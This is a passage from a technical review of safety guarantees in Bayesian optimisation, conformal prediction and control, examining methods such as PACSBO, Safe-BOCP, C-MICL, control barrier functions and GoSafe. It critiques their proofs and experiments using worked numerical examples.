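With 5,000 functions, norms that span a range of 10, and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.17. By Hoeffding's inequality, the resulting bound is at least as large as the true norm with probability 1 − δ. In an example with a true norm of 1, the bound fell from 5.71 after 5 measurements to 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

The probability 1 − δ accounts only for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample of random functions. The engineer can make the margin as small as she likes by drawing more functions, but this has no effect on whether the true norm is below the average. Formally, the guarantee is about her one fixed function, but it assumes something very close to what it is meant to establish. The norms of the random functions also depend on how large she allows the weights of the bumps to be, so her choice of that limit partly determines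 the norm bound she gets.

Tokmak and colleagues say the assumption is likely to fail when the true norm is very large, the measurements are few and the limit on the weights is too low. The function with the dip at −5.5 is such a case. They reduce the risk by allowing larger weights and also estimating the norm on smaller regions around the measurements, where the data are denser. If the assumption still fails, PACSBO also has the prediction of a neural network trained on SafeOpt runs where the true norm was known. That prediction may also be too low when the true norm is large and the measurements are few. In one test, they deliberately set the weights too low for a function with norm 2. SafeOpt, with a similarly optimistic norm bound of 0.4, tried an unsafe option, while PACSBO stayed safe. But they concede that the probabilistic bound means little at such settings, so it was probably the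 network, which has no guarantee, that kept PACSBO safe. They left a safety proof for the whole algorithm to future work.

### Bounds from random samples

Later papers by the same group replace Hoeffding's inequality with the *scenario approach*, a technique from control engineering. This means drawing many samples of a random quantity, choosing the tightest bound that covers them, and proving that a further sample will probably satisfy it.

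*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* uses random samples to bound the measurement noise. Before the first trial, the algorithm draws 71 samples from the noise distribution and takes the largest absolute value as its bound. If more than 10% of the distribution lay beyond that bound, all 71 draws must have missed that part, which happens with probability at most 0.9⁷¹, or about 0.06%. The number of draws grows slowly during the run, reaching 171 by the 200th trial, to keep the chance that more than 10% of the distribution ever lies beyond the bound below 0.1%.

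The function can stay fixed in this argument because the noise really is random. The method works for noise with heavy tails and for noise that is worse at some settings than at others. But the engineer must be able to sample from the true noise distribution, including at gains she hasn't tried, and she still needs to know the norm.

The published proof doesn't establish the safety theorem's claim that a whole run is safe with probability at least 90%. It treats the noise bounds as if they all held together with that probability, but the noise theorem limits the chance of exceeding the bound to 10% only in each trial separately. For two trials, adding the risks gives a limit of 20% on the chance of exceeding at least one bound. The method may well be safer than this, because the confidence band needs only the sum of the squared noise values to stay below the sum of the squared bounds, which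 is much more likely than every bound holding.

The experiments don't settle the matter either. In a comparison with heavy-tailed noise, the standard method produced violations and the new one didn't, but the standard method was run with the noise level R set to 0.00001, when the noise had a standard deviation of up to about 0.2. An error that large would cause problems for any method, whatever the shape of the tails. In a simulation of a robot arm, the new method ran 200 trials without a violation, but with the unknown norms simply set to 1. The paper itself remarks that most algorithms fix β at some number, which makes their guarantees "mundane in practice", and fixing the norm has much the same effect.

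*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* applies the scenario approach to the norm. Like PACSBO, it draws random functions that fit the measurements, but it assumes that the true norm is one more independent draw from the same distribution as their norms. With 1,000 random functions and an allowed 10% chance of underestimating the norm, the method can discard nearly 80 of the largest norms and use the largest one left. If the assumption holds, roughly 8% of further draws would exceed this value. The margin below 10% allows for random variation in the sample.

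The paper proves safety for the whole run with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, at the settings in its experiments. This is a weak guarantee for a hard constraint, and it differs in kind from SafeOpt's because part of the probability now refers to the function. Suppose 1,000 engineers tune different carts, whose norms follow the assumed distribution. Up to 100 of them may get a norm estimate that is too low. If one of them repeats her run with fresh noise, her cart's norm is still unusually large, and she may see violations far more often than 11% of the time.

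The paper acknowledges that in the usual setting nature has fixed the function, that nobody can sample from nature's distribution, and that its assumption "essentially" makes the setting Bayesian. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, from the same group, classifies the earlier estimates of norms and Lipschitz constants as either heuristic or *marginal*, meaning that the guarantee holds on average over randomly drawn cases.

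In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too low for two (1%), well within the permitted 10%. But all 200 were random sums of kernel bumps, much like the functions the method itself generates. A smooth function with a single narrow dip would be a harder test, and random sums of this kind are unlikely to produce one.

### From random norms to random functions

An engineer who already treats the unknown function as a random draw does not need to estimate its norm. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* applies the scenario approach directly to the function. The engineer chooses a set of basic shapes and a distribution for their weights. The computer draws many random functions built from these shapes, adjusts each to fit the measurements, and uses their lowest and highest values at every option as the confidence band. The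 shapes may include jumps, which smooth kernels handle badly.

The argument again depends on the true function being one more draw. In one example with 1,000 options, the computer drew 674 functions, and 28 of them touched the edge of the band. If the true function is the 675th draw, it is as likely as any other to be one of those that define the edge, so the chance that it goes outside the band is about 28 in 675, or 4%. The theorem gives a higher upper bound of 10% because it allows for an unlucky set of draws. An older version of the theorem, which doesn't count how many functions touch the edge, would have required 21,338 draws.

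The paper assumes that the true function follows the distribution produced by fitting random functions to the data. In a Bayesian method, a correct prior is enough to make the stated probabilities right. It isn't enough here, because the fitting procedure generally gives a different distribution from the Bayesian posterior.

Its safety theorem also covers only one trial at a time. At the 10% setting, each trial may be unsafe with probability 10%, so a run of 20 trials could average two violations without contradicting the theorem. To protect the whole run, the engineer would have to set a much smaller risk per trial, which requires more random functions and widens the band.

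The researchers tried the method on a Furuta pendulum, a motor-driven arm that turns horizontally with a pendulum hinged at its end. They tuned two of the four gains of the controller that keeps the pendulum upright, using a grid of 10,201 combinations and starting from one known to be safe. A trial violated the constraints if the arm turned more than 90 degrees from its zero position or the pendulum leaned more than 45 degrees. The random functions were sums of kernel functions with normally distributed weights, and the researchers assumed that measurement errors never exceeded 0.05. None of the 20 trials violated the constraints, and the pendulum swung much less with the best gains they found than with the original ones.

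The group had already tuned the same two gains on a Furuta pendulum with two earlier methods, also without a violation. It collected 15 samples with PACSBO and ran 30 trials with PACSBO's successor, which started from almost the same gains as the latest method. The three methods make different assumptions about the unknown function, but none produced a violation on the pendulum, so these runs don't show which assumption, if any, is right. The gains around the starting point may be safe over a wide area, in which case much cruder methods would have done as well. For the latest method, even a correct assumption would have allowed two violations on average, so the claim that all 20 trials were safe depends on the measured angles.

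## Guarantees that permit a chosen rate of violations

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical technique for putting error bounds around any model's predictions. Unlike the methods so far, it needs no assumptions about how the unknown function behaves at untested options. In exchange, its users accept errors at a rate they choose. Its basic guarantee also applies only to cases drawn at random, and an optimiser doesn't draw its cases that way.

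### How conformal prediction works

Suppose the engineer has a model that predicts the cart's clearance at any gain, and a test rail with foam at both ends, so crashes do no harm. She draws 19 gains at random between −10 and −2, runs a trial at each, and records how far the prediction was from the measurement. These errors are the *calibration scores*. If the largest is 3 cm and the model predicts 14 cm at a new gain, her *prediction set* is the interval from 11 to 17 cm.

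If she draws the new gain in the same way as the other 19, its error is equally likely to have any rank among all 20. It is the largest with probability 1/20, so the interval contains the new measurement with probability at least 95%. In general, with N scores and an allowed error rate α, she uses the kth smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(N + 1) rounded up. With 99 scores and α = 5%, that is the 95th smallest.

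The argument requires the 20 cases to be *exchangeable*, which means that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. She must also train the model on other data. The theorem then states that

P[Y ∈ C(X)] ≥ 1 − α,

where X is the new input, Y its measured outcome and C(X) the prediction set. It needs no kernel, norm bound, Lipschitz constant or noise model. If her model is poor, the intervals are wide, but they are still valid.

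This guarantee, called *marginal coverage*, is an average over new gains and over calibration samples. With a large calibration sample, the theorem would still hold if her intervals were wrong at every gain above −2.4, the top 5% of her range, and right at every gain below it. With only 19 scores, there is also a 13.5% chance that her sample gives intervals that cover less than 90% of new cases.

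She would prefer 95% coverage at each gain separately. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, note that this is generally impossible for continuous inputs without further assumptions. Even where it is possible, the uncovered 5% can dominate the expected loss. They show that the worst expected loss of an action is

(worst loss inside the set) + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

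whenever the loss outside is larger. If the worst outcome inside the set costs one hour of repairs and the worst outside costs 1,000 hours, the worst expected loss at α = 5% is about 51 hours, nearly all of it from outcomes outside the set.

### Limiting the share of unsafe trials

If the real cart must never crash, the engineer can't calibrate on random gains, because some of them are unsafe. Safe-BOCP, the algorithm in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023), instead adjusts the error bands during the search. Like SafeOpt, it starts from options known to be safe, but it needs no norm bound. It sets the multiplier β according to how many trials have been unsafe so far.

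The method keeps a running balance, which goes up after an unsafe trial and down after a safe one. It then picks β so that, if the Gaussian process model were right, the band at any one option would contain the true value with probability equal to the balance. At a balance of 1 or more, β is infinite and only the starting options remain available.

Suppose the engineer plans 50 trials and allows 30% of them to be unsafe. If the balance starts at zero and the step size is the one Zhang and colleagues use in their simulations, an unsafe trial adds 1.45 to the balance and a safe one subtracts 0.55.

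| Stage | Balance | β |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After an unsafe first trial | 1.45 | infinite |
| After one safe trial | 0.90 | 1.6 |
| After two safe trials | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| After three safe trials | −0.20 | 0 |

At β = 0, the algorithm admits any gain whose predicted clearance is above the threshold, with no margin at all.

If the measurements are free of noise, the share of unsafe trials in the run cannot exceed 30%, whatever the clearance function looks like. This follows almost entirely from the rule that when too many violations push the balance above 1, the algorithm must stay at the starting options until the balance falls. She therefore cannot use the result to judge whether the error bands are any good. She would have the same guarantee if she tried gains at random until 15 trials had been unsafe and then stayed at a safe starting gain.

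Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for any target violation rate above zero, but the target has to allow at least one violation. With 50 trials, one unsafe trial is a rate of 2%, which exceeds a target of 1%. The algorithm can't rule out an unsafe first trial, so it cannot enforce a hard constraint.

The theorem also doesn't cover the gain that the algorithm finally returns. After the last trial, the algorithm returns the member of its current safe set with the highest lower bound on the objective. If the run has gone well, β may be zero by then, so this gain may be untried and have little or no safety margin. With noise-free measurements, the engineer can avoid this by returning only a gain that she has tried and found safe.

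The second version of the algorithm handles noise by counting a trial as unsafe unless its reading exceeds the threshold by a margin. For 25 trials, a 10% failure probability and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm, this margin is 2.6 cm, so the engineer would count any clearance reading below 12.6 cm as a violation. The guarantee is now probabilistic, in that the share of truly unsafe trials stays within the target with probability at least 90%. It requires independent noise and a known bound on how often large errors occur.

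In simulations on a one-dimensional problem, Zhang and colleagues gave both algorithms a kernel whose length scale was three times too long. Over 50 trials, Safe-BOCP kept its violation rate within the 30% target and reached 97.5% of the best possible value by trial 20. SafeOpt reached 94.5% by trial 25, and more than 30% of its trials had been unsafe by then. With the right kernel and a valid norm bound, SafeOpt's assumptions held, and it reached about 83% in 20 trials with no violations. Safe-BOCP, with a 10% target that allowed two violations, did only slightly better, reaching 84.5%.

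They also tested film recommendations for ten users, counting a film as unsafe if the user rated it below 4 out of 5. Safe-BOCP kept the share of unsafe films within each target. SafeOpt, run with a guessed norm bound of 3, missed its target of zero unsafe films. A limit on the share of failures suits this problem, since a disappointing film does little harm. In a simulated chemical reactor, Safe-BOCP met its target at every noise level they tried, while SafeOpt met its target only when the noise was large enough to widen its bands.

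### A long-run proportion in a learned safety filter

A *safety filter* lets a vehicle follow its usual controller but switches to a more cautious one when danger seems near. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, study filters that estimate danger with a neural network, which can be badly wrong in situations unlike its training data. After each new camera image, their method, ACoFi, compares the previous estimate with an updated one, and it widens its safety margin when the estimates have understated the danger.

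ACoFi uses *adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021 for data that arrive over time and need not be exchangeable. It replaces the fixed error rate with a working rate αₜ, updated by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the latest interval missed and 0 otherwise, and λ is a step size. A miss lowers the working rate and so widens the next interval. After T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ)/(λT). With α = α₁ = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, this is 17/T. Over 600 steps the share of misses is therefore at most 23%, but over 20 steps the bound is 105%, which is no limit at all.

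For ACoFi, a miss means that the network's safety estimate fell by more than the margin. The theorem therefore limits disagreement between successive estimates by the same network. If the network fails to detect an obstacle, its estimates can stay consistent until the collision. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft, and they don't claim that the cautious controller is safe.

The paper also overstates the result in a corollary, which puts the long-run share of steps under the usual controller that satisfy the constraint on the estimated safety value at 1 − α or more. The theorem counts misses over all steps, and they could all occur under the usual controller. In one experiment with α = 0.2, that controller ran for about 576 of 1,000 steps, so the theorem would allow 200 misses in those steps, or 35%.

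The experiments used a simple simulated car that only steers, and CarGoal, a harder driving task from a standard benchmark. The table gives the average number of unsafe steps per run, out of about 600 for the simple car and 1,000 for CarGoal.

| Test | Usual controller only | Filter with a fixed margin | ACoFi, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car, as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Simple car, speed and steering disturbed | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
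| CarGoal | 287.2 | 140.1 | 36.0 |

ACoFi clearly did better than the fixed margin. However, Huriot and colleagues counted a step as unsafe when the network's own estimate fell below a threshold, so their figures are not collision counts. In CarGoal, both filters reached only about one goal per run, compared with six for the usual controller.

### Learned constraints inside mathematical programs

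Many planning problems are *mixed-integer programs*, in which a solver minimises an objective subject to equations and inequalities, and some variables must be whole numbers. If nobody knows the formula for a constraint, an engineer can train a model on data and write the model into the program in place of the formula. As with other estimated safe sets, the solver's optimum often violates the real constraint.

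Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues proposed a heuristic that trains many models on random resamples of the data and accepts a design only if at least a fraction 1 − α of them predict that it is safe. Agreement between the models doesn't prove that the design is safe, because they are all trained on the same data and can make the same errors. Each extra model also makes the optimisation program larger and slower to solve.

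Ovalle and colleagues use conformal prediction instead, in a method they call C-MICL. They train one model ĥ to predict the outcome and a second model û to predict the size of ĥ's errors. The calibration score is the actual error divided by û, and q is the conformal quantile of these scores. If the outcome must be at least 50, the program requires

ĥ(x) − q·û(x) ≥ 50.

If ĥ predicts 53, û is 1.5 and q is 1.8, the left side is 50.3 and the design passes.

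Their first test was to design a reactor that turns methane into hydrogen and benzene. The solver set five variables, such as temperature and reactor length, to minimise cost while keeping the product flow at 50 or more. They generated 1,000 random designs with a simulator, used 800 for training and 200 for calibration, and solved 100 problems with randomly drawn costs. With a target of 90%, C-MICL's optima met the real constraint in at least 90% of the problems for all four model types. Single learned models never reached 90%, and the ensembles came close only with neural networks. C-MICL's objective values were about 7% worse than the heuristics', but it was about a hundred times faster than the ensembles.

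The second test was to choose the cheapest palatable basket of 25 foods that met requirements for 12 nutrients. C-MICL was again the only method to reach 90%. The "real" palatability was the output of a larger neural network trained on 5,000 baskets, so the test measured agreement with that network rather than with people's tastes.

### Testing C-MICL's assumption

Under C-MICL's theorem, any design that passes the conformal constraint is truly feasible with probability at least 1 − α. The theorem assumes (Assumption 4.1) that, once we know whether a design is truly feasible, learning that it passed doesn't change the probability that its prediction set is correct.

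The proof assumes that when an infeasible design passes, its prediction set is correct with probability at least 1 − α. But a design passes only if every value in its prediction set is acceptable, so the set for an infeasible design that passes never contains the true value. The assumption can therefore hold only if no infeasible design ever passes, which is a stronger result than the theorem is meant to establish.

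Ovalle and colleagues defend the assumption mainly for truly feasible designs, where it is more plausible. But it is not enough for the assumption to hold only for those designs, as the following example with 1,000 random designs and 90% coverage shows.

| | Truly feasible | Truly infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| All designs | 100 | 900 |
| Prediction set correct | 90 | 810 |
| Passes the constraint | 60 | 90 |
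| Passes, and set correct | 54 | 0 |

Coverage is 90% in both groups. It is also 90% among feasible designs that pass, as the assumption requires. Yet 90 of the 150 designs that pass are infeasible, so a design picked at random from the 150 has only a 40% chance of being safe. Most random designs are infeasible in the reactor problem too, where the required flow lies in the top fifth of outputs.

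If we ignore measurement noise, coverage limits the share of random designs that are infeasible but still pass. At α = 10%, such designs make up at most 10% of all designs. But if only 15% of designs pass, up to two-thirds of the passing designs could be infeasible.

To support the assumption, Ovalle and colleagues checked coverage on 1,000 new random designs. For the reactor with a neural network, coverage was 95.4% among feasible designs and 89.3% among infeasible ones. This confirms that the prediction sets work on random designs, but the assumption concerns designs that pass. It would be more relevant to count how many of the infeasible designs with incorrect sets also passed.

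The C-MICL paper acknowledges that the calibration data define the region in which the solver searches, which would invalidate the usual conformal guarantee. It calls an assumption of this kind an unavoidable compromise. The theorem therefore gives no independent reason to trust the selected optimum, and the case for C-MICL rests on its measured feasibility rates. These rates are encouraging, but all 100 reactor problems for a given model used the same calibration set, so they are weak evidence of how the results would vary with a different one.

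### Coverage after selection

An optimiser's choice is not exchangeable with random calibration designs because it depends on the calibration data through q and comes from an unusual part of the design space, such as the cheapest corner. Collecting more random designs reduces the dependence on the calibration data, but the choice still comes from an unusual part of the space.

Coverage carries over to an optimised decision if the decision does not affect the unknown quantity. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, apply conformal sets to problems such as ordering stock for an online grocer. Suppose a conformal set puts tomorrow's demand at no more than 120 crates, with 95% coverage. Any order of at least 120 crates is then sufficient whenever the set is correct, so the grocer can choose among those orders by any criterion. In the reactor,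 by contrast, each new design has its own unknown outcome.

*Decoupled Conformal Optimisation* (2026), one of several recent papers that offer partial fixes, separates the data used to tune a prediction method from the data used to calibrate it. This deals with the dependence on calibration data, but the final case must still resemble the calibration cases.

Weighting can correct for a known difference between the distributions of the calibration designs and the optimiser's choices. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Li, 2026) studies prediction sets that give more weight to calibration cases from regions where new cases are more common. Suppose the optimiser's choices are spread evenly over a region that contains 1% of random designs. A 95% interval of finite width needs at least 19 calibration designs in that region, so the engineer would need about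 1,900 in total. This total grows without limit as the region shrinks to a point.

A factory could also calibrate its safety margin on the optimiser's past choices. Suppose it solves a similar design problem every day with randomly varying prices, and over 19 days the model overestimated the output of the chosen design by at most 2 units. If the days are exchangeable and the selection procedure stays the same, today's overestimate exceeds 2 with probability at most 5%. If the required output is 50, the factory can run today's design only when its predicted output is at least 52, and otherwise run a known safe design. It then runs an unsafe design with probability at most 5%. If the factory instead added the 2-unit margin to the optimisation constraint, the solver would choose different designs and the 19 past days would no longer be comparable.

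*Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) shows that choosing between valid prediction sets can also destroy coverage. Suppose 20 methods each produce a set for the same outcome. Each time, one method picked at random returns an empty set and the other 19 return the set of all possible values. Each method's set contains the outcome 95% of the time, but someone who always picks the smallest set gets the empty one, which never contains the outcome.

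One remedy is to divide the allowed error rate by 20, as in a union bound. Hegazy and colleagues propose a remedy that needs a smaller reduction, which makes the choice partly random so that it depends less on the data. In one version, halving each method's error rate from 5% to 2.5% is enough to keep 95% coverage after selection, whatever the number of methods. However, the user doesn't always get the smallest set.

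A physician choosing between treatments faces the same problem, because the treatment that looks best may be the one whose prediction set is wrong. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, therefore require coverage for the outcome of the action the user chooses based on the sets. They give a procedure with a finite-sample guarantee for a finite list of actions, and test it in simulations and on data from an email-marketing experiment. The guarantee is an average over people, so it can fail for a particular kind of patient.

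### Three meanings of "95% safe"

Suppose 100 engineers each tune a cart in 50 trials, with or without noise depending on the method, and each has a guarantee that someone might call "95% safe".

| Guarantee | What it allows |
|---|---|
| 95% of runs have no violation | About 5 engineers have violations, possibly many each, and the other 95 have none |
| 95% of trials are safe | Every engineer has up to 2 violations, or 200 in total |
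| 95% of random cases are covered | About 5% of prediction sets are wrong at random gains, with no limit on violations at gains an optimiser picks |

SafeOpt gives the first guarantee if its constants are valid, Safe-BOCP gives the second if measurements are noise-free, and ordinary conformal prediction gives the third.

If 95% of runs have no violation, then at least 95% of trials are safe on average, but the reverse doesn't hold.

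An engineer could use conformal prediction to cover all of 50 randomly drawn gains with probability 95%. By the union bound, an error rate of 0.1% at each gain would be enough, which requires at least 999 calibration trials. But this guarantee would not apply to a search that uses earlier results to choose the next gain.

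## Safety over time in controlled systems

To keep a machine safe indefinitely, a controller must avoid every state from which a violation is inevitable. A cart is in such a state when it has not yet reached a buffer but is moving too fast to stop before it. These states are easy to calculate for a car approaching a wall.

### States from which the car can still stop

Let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed towards it, and a the hardest braking the car can manage. The constraint is d ≥ 0. The stopping distance is v²/(2a), as in Saligrama's braking example, so the car can avoid the wall exactly when

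v² ≤ 2ad.

With a = 5 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop. At one metre from the wall, the highest safe speed is about 3.2 metres per second.

The states that satisfy this condition form a *control-invariant set*. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, define this as a set in which, from every state, some choice of controls keeps the system inside the set for ever. For the car, that choice is full braking. The speed then falls at rate a and the distance at rate v, so v² and 2ad both fall at rate 2av. This keeps 2ad − v² constant until the car stops, so if it starts at zero or above, it stays there. From any state outside the set, the car hits the wall whatever the driver does, so this is the true safe set for the problem.

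Containment is not quite enough for a controller that must stay inside its estimated set. Suppose the engineer is cautious and allows only states with d ≥ 1 and v ≤ 3. Every such state satisfies the braking condition, since 9 ≤ 10. But a car at d = 1 and v = 3 leaves the set in the next instant even under full braking, so a controller required to stay in the set has no permitted action.

### Backup controllers and safety filters

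The simplest way to stay safe is to keep a *backup controller* ready, in this case full braking, and never enter a state from which it would fail. A safety filter can enforce this by predicting the state each proposed action would lead to, and applying the backup instead if the backup would fail from that state.

Suppose the filter decides every 0.1 seconds, and the car is 11.2 metres from the wall and travelling at 10 metres per second. If the driver wants to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the car would reach 10.2 metres per second by the next decision, with 10.19 metres left. It would need 10.40 metres to stop, so the filter brakes instead. If the driver wants to coast, the car would have 10.2 metres left and need 10 metres to stop, so the filter does not intervene.

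The filter keeps the car safe whether the usual controller is a person, a neural network or a random number generator, as long as the filter's prediction is right and the backup works. The conformal filter in the last section had no such guarantee.

### Barrier functions

For most machines nobody can write down the true safe set as easily as for the car. Engineers therefore look for a *certificate*, a function whose properties prove that some set is control-invariant. The usual kind is a *control barrier function* B. The set C of states with B ≥ 0 must satisfy the constraint everywhere, and at every state in C some available control must achieve

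dB/dt ≥ −α(B),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may fall, but only slowly when it is close to zero. If the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u under control u, then dB/dt = ∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u), so a computer can check the inequality at any one state without simulating the future.

The proof is short when α(B) = kB for a constant k > 0. Suppose B is positive at the start and the controller always picks a control that satisfies the inequality. While the state is in C,

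d/dt(eᵏᵗB) = eᵏᵗ(dB/dt + kB) ≥ 0.

So eᵏᵗB never decreases, and B(t) ≥ e⁻ᵏᵗB(0) > 0. The state would have to reach a point where B = 0 before leaving C, which this bound rules out. If the state starts exactly on the boundary, the proof needs an extra condition, such as the inequality also holding just outside C.

For the car, B = 2ad − v² works. If the car brakes at rate u, then dB/dt = −2v(a − u), and the inequality becomes u ≥ a − kB/(2v). With k = 1 and a speed of 10 metres per second, the car needn't brake when it is 20 metres from the wall. At 15 metres it must brake at at least 2.5 metres per second squared, and at 10 metres it must brake at the maximum of 5. A filter built on B can therefore correct the driver gradually, by choosing the permitted action closest to the one the driver requests.

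### Learned dynamics and learned safe sets

All of this assumed that a is 5. On a wet road where a is really 3, a car travelling at 10 metres per second that starts to brake 10 metres from the wall hits it at 6.3 metres per second. The proof is still valid, but only for a car whose a is 5. If the engineer estimates a from data, she can use a lower confidence bound, as with Saligrama's braking controller. More complicated dynamics need a bound that is uniform over all the states the machine might reach, and a run-time check has to detect if the model stops being true.

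One can also learn the safe set itself by experiment. SafeOpt cannot cross a band of unsafe gains, because it must commit to a gain before the trial and then wait for the outcome. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, point out that an engineer can watch a robot during the trial and intervene. Their algorithm learns which pairs of controller settings and starting states are safe, where a pair counts as safe only if the constraint holds throughout the run. It works in three stages:

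1. Run SafeOpt on the settings, always from the usual starting state.
2. Try certified pairs with other starting states, to learn from which states a backup would work.
3. Try settings from anywhere in the range, including ones that may be unsafe, and switch to a certified backup when the state reaches the edge of the region where one is known.

In its third stage, GoSafe can test settings beyond the unsafe band. By its safety theorem, no trial violates a constraint at any time, with probability at least 1 − δ. When GoSafe switches to the backup, the current state and the backup form a certified pair, so the proof reduces to SafeOpt's. The proof therefore needs SafeOpt's assumptions, including a bound on the RKHS norm and Lipschitz constants that cover states as well as settings. It also requires that the algorithm can observe the state continuously.

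Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, tuning two gains. After 20 trials of ordinary SafeOpt and 100 trials from other starting states, the global search found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The algorithm had to cut short most of the global trials, but they report that the pole never dropped across multiple runs. A method that tolerates failures found a similar controller in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another.

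The backups prevented failures, but the theorem doesn't cover these runs. The researchers fixed β at 3 instead of computing it from a norm bound, measured the state only 50 times a second, and triggered the backup at a threshold they set by hand.

### Proof for safety, sampling for performance

In *model predictive control*, a computer plans the next 10 or 20 inputs, applies the first, then plans again from the new state. Finding a plan that satisfies the constraints and minimises an objective function can take too long when the machine being controlled moves fast. A neural network can propose plans much faster, but some of them will be unsafe.

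*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier filter that always keeps a valid plan in reserve. Every valid plan must end in a *terminal set*, a small control-invariant set around the target where a simple known controller keeps the system safe. After the machine applies the first input of a valid plan, the remaining inputs, followed by one from the terminal controller, form a valid plan for the next step. By induction, a machine that starts with a valid plan always has one.

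At each step the filter simulates the network's proposal and uses it only if the predicted path satisfies every constraint, ends in the terminal set and has an objective value at most slightly above the reserve plan's. The constraints therefore hold at every step for any network, even an untrained one. The theorem assumes that the model is exact, that a valid plan exists at the start, and that the terminal controller works throughout the terminal set.

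Clement and colleagues use sampling to estimate how often the filter will accept the network's plans and how good the resulting control will be, since the theorem covers neither. They ran 3,000 episodes with random starting states for each trained network, which by Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 2.5 percentage points on both averages with 95% confidence. For a robot arm reaching into a shelf, the filter accepts at least 94.3% of plans on average, and the cost differs from that of full optimisation by at most 2.8% on average.

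This division of labour is sensible because, if the 3,000 episodes were unrepresentative, the arm would move less efficiently than expected but would still satisfy its constraints.

Across four simulated tasks, the learned controllers violated a constraint in 0.6% to 7.0% of episodes without the filter and in none with it. Each decision with the filter took less than half a millisecond, compared with averages of 12 to 35 milliseconds for full optimisation. For the arm and a vehicle among obstacles, the theorem already implied that there would be no violations, because the simulator used the same model as the controller. For a quadcopter and a chain of masses, Clement and colleagues checked the terminal controller only at densely sampled states, so the theorem depends on an assumption they have not proved. They also say that the guarantee doesn't extend to noisy measurements.

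How much the network helps depends on the first plan. When the first plan was already optimal, the reserve plan alone performed at most 1.6% worse than full optimisation on average, and on the arm it did slightly better than the network. When the arm started with a poor plan, the reserve plan alone performed 71% worse than full optimisation, and the network reduced this gap to 5.3%.

### Verifying a learned certificate

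Barrier functions are hard to find by hand, so researchers often train a neural network to be one. Training typically penalises the network at each sampled state where it violates the barrier inequality. A network that satisfies the inequality at every sampled state may still violate it between them, just as the cart's clearance could dip between two safe gains.

Let m(x) be the largest value of dB/dt + kB that any available control can achieve at state x. The certificate is valid only if m(x) ≥ 0 throughout C. Suppose x is a single number and a computer finds m ≥ 0.02 at points 0.01 apart across C. Every unchecked point is then within 0.005 of a checked one. If m changes by at most 4 per unit of x, it can't drop by more than 4 × 0.005 = 0.02 over that distance, so the check proves that m ≥ 0 throughout C. Without a limit on the slope, the check proves this only at the points themselves.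 Even with a limit, a grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six.

Another approach is to divide the region into cells and compute a lower bound on m over each cell. Take m(x) = x² − x + 0.3 on the interval from 0 to 1, where its smallest value is 0.05. Over the whole interval, x² is at least 0 and x is at most 1, so m is at least −0.7, which is too low to prove that m ≥ 0. With 20 cells of width 0.05, the same reasoning gives a bound of at least 0 in every cell, which proves that m ≥ 0 on the whole interval. Only the cells where m is close to zero need to be small.

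Vertovec and colleagues use tighter bounds of this kind and keep splitting the cells that remain undecided. They verified networks for six systems with two to four state variables. The quickest verification took 1.7 seconds and 1,432 cells, and the slowest took 36 minutes and about three million cells. A general-purpose solver took 635 and 1,820 seconds on two networks that the new method verified in 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, and timed out on two others.

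One of the six systems is a drone that flies at constant speed past an obstacle. It never turns back while it is inside the box of states that the check covers, so it must eventually leave the box. The set that the network certifies is therefore not control-invariant by the paper's own definition. The formula that Vertovec and colleagues verify doesn't require B to be negative at the edge of the box. They have proved that a drone starting inside the certified set won't hit the obstacle before it leaves the box.

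*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that can also prove that a certificate is wrong. The certificates are piecewise linear networks, so the boundary of C consists of flat pieces. For a system without control inputs, C is invariant exactly when the motion at every point of every piece is inwards or along the surface. The algorithm finds all the pieces and checks each one. In tests on 24 networks, it proved each certificate right or wrong.

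| State variables | Certificates proved valid | Certificates proved invalid | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 13 minutes |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 5.5 hours |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 6.3 hours |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 8.6 hours |

Seven of the 24 trained certificates were invalid, which is a good reason not to trust one without verification. But a system can be safe even if its trained certificate is invalid. In the six-variable system, every variable shrinks towards zero from any start, so 1 − |x|² is a valid certificate that anyone can check by hand. Two of the four networks trained for this system still failed. Ren and colleagues also report that an earlier method verified only five of the 24, all for the two-variable system.

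### Whole-region and sampled checks under random noise

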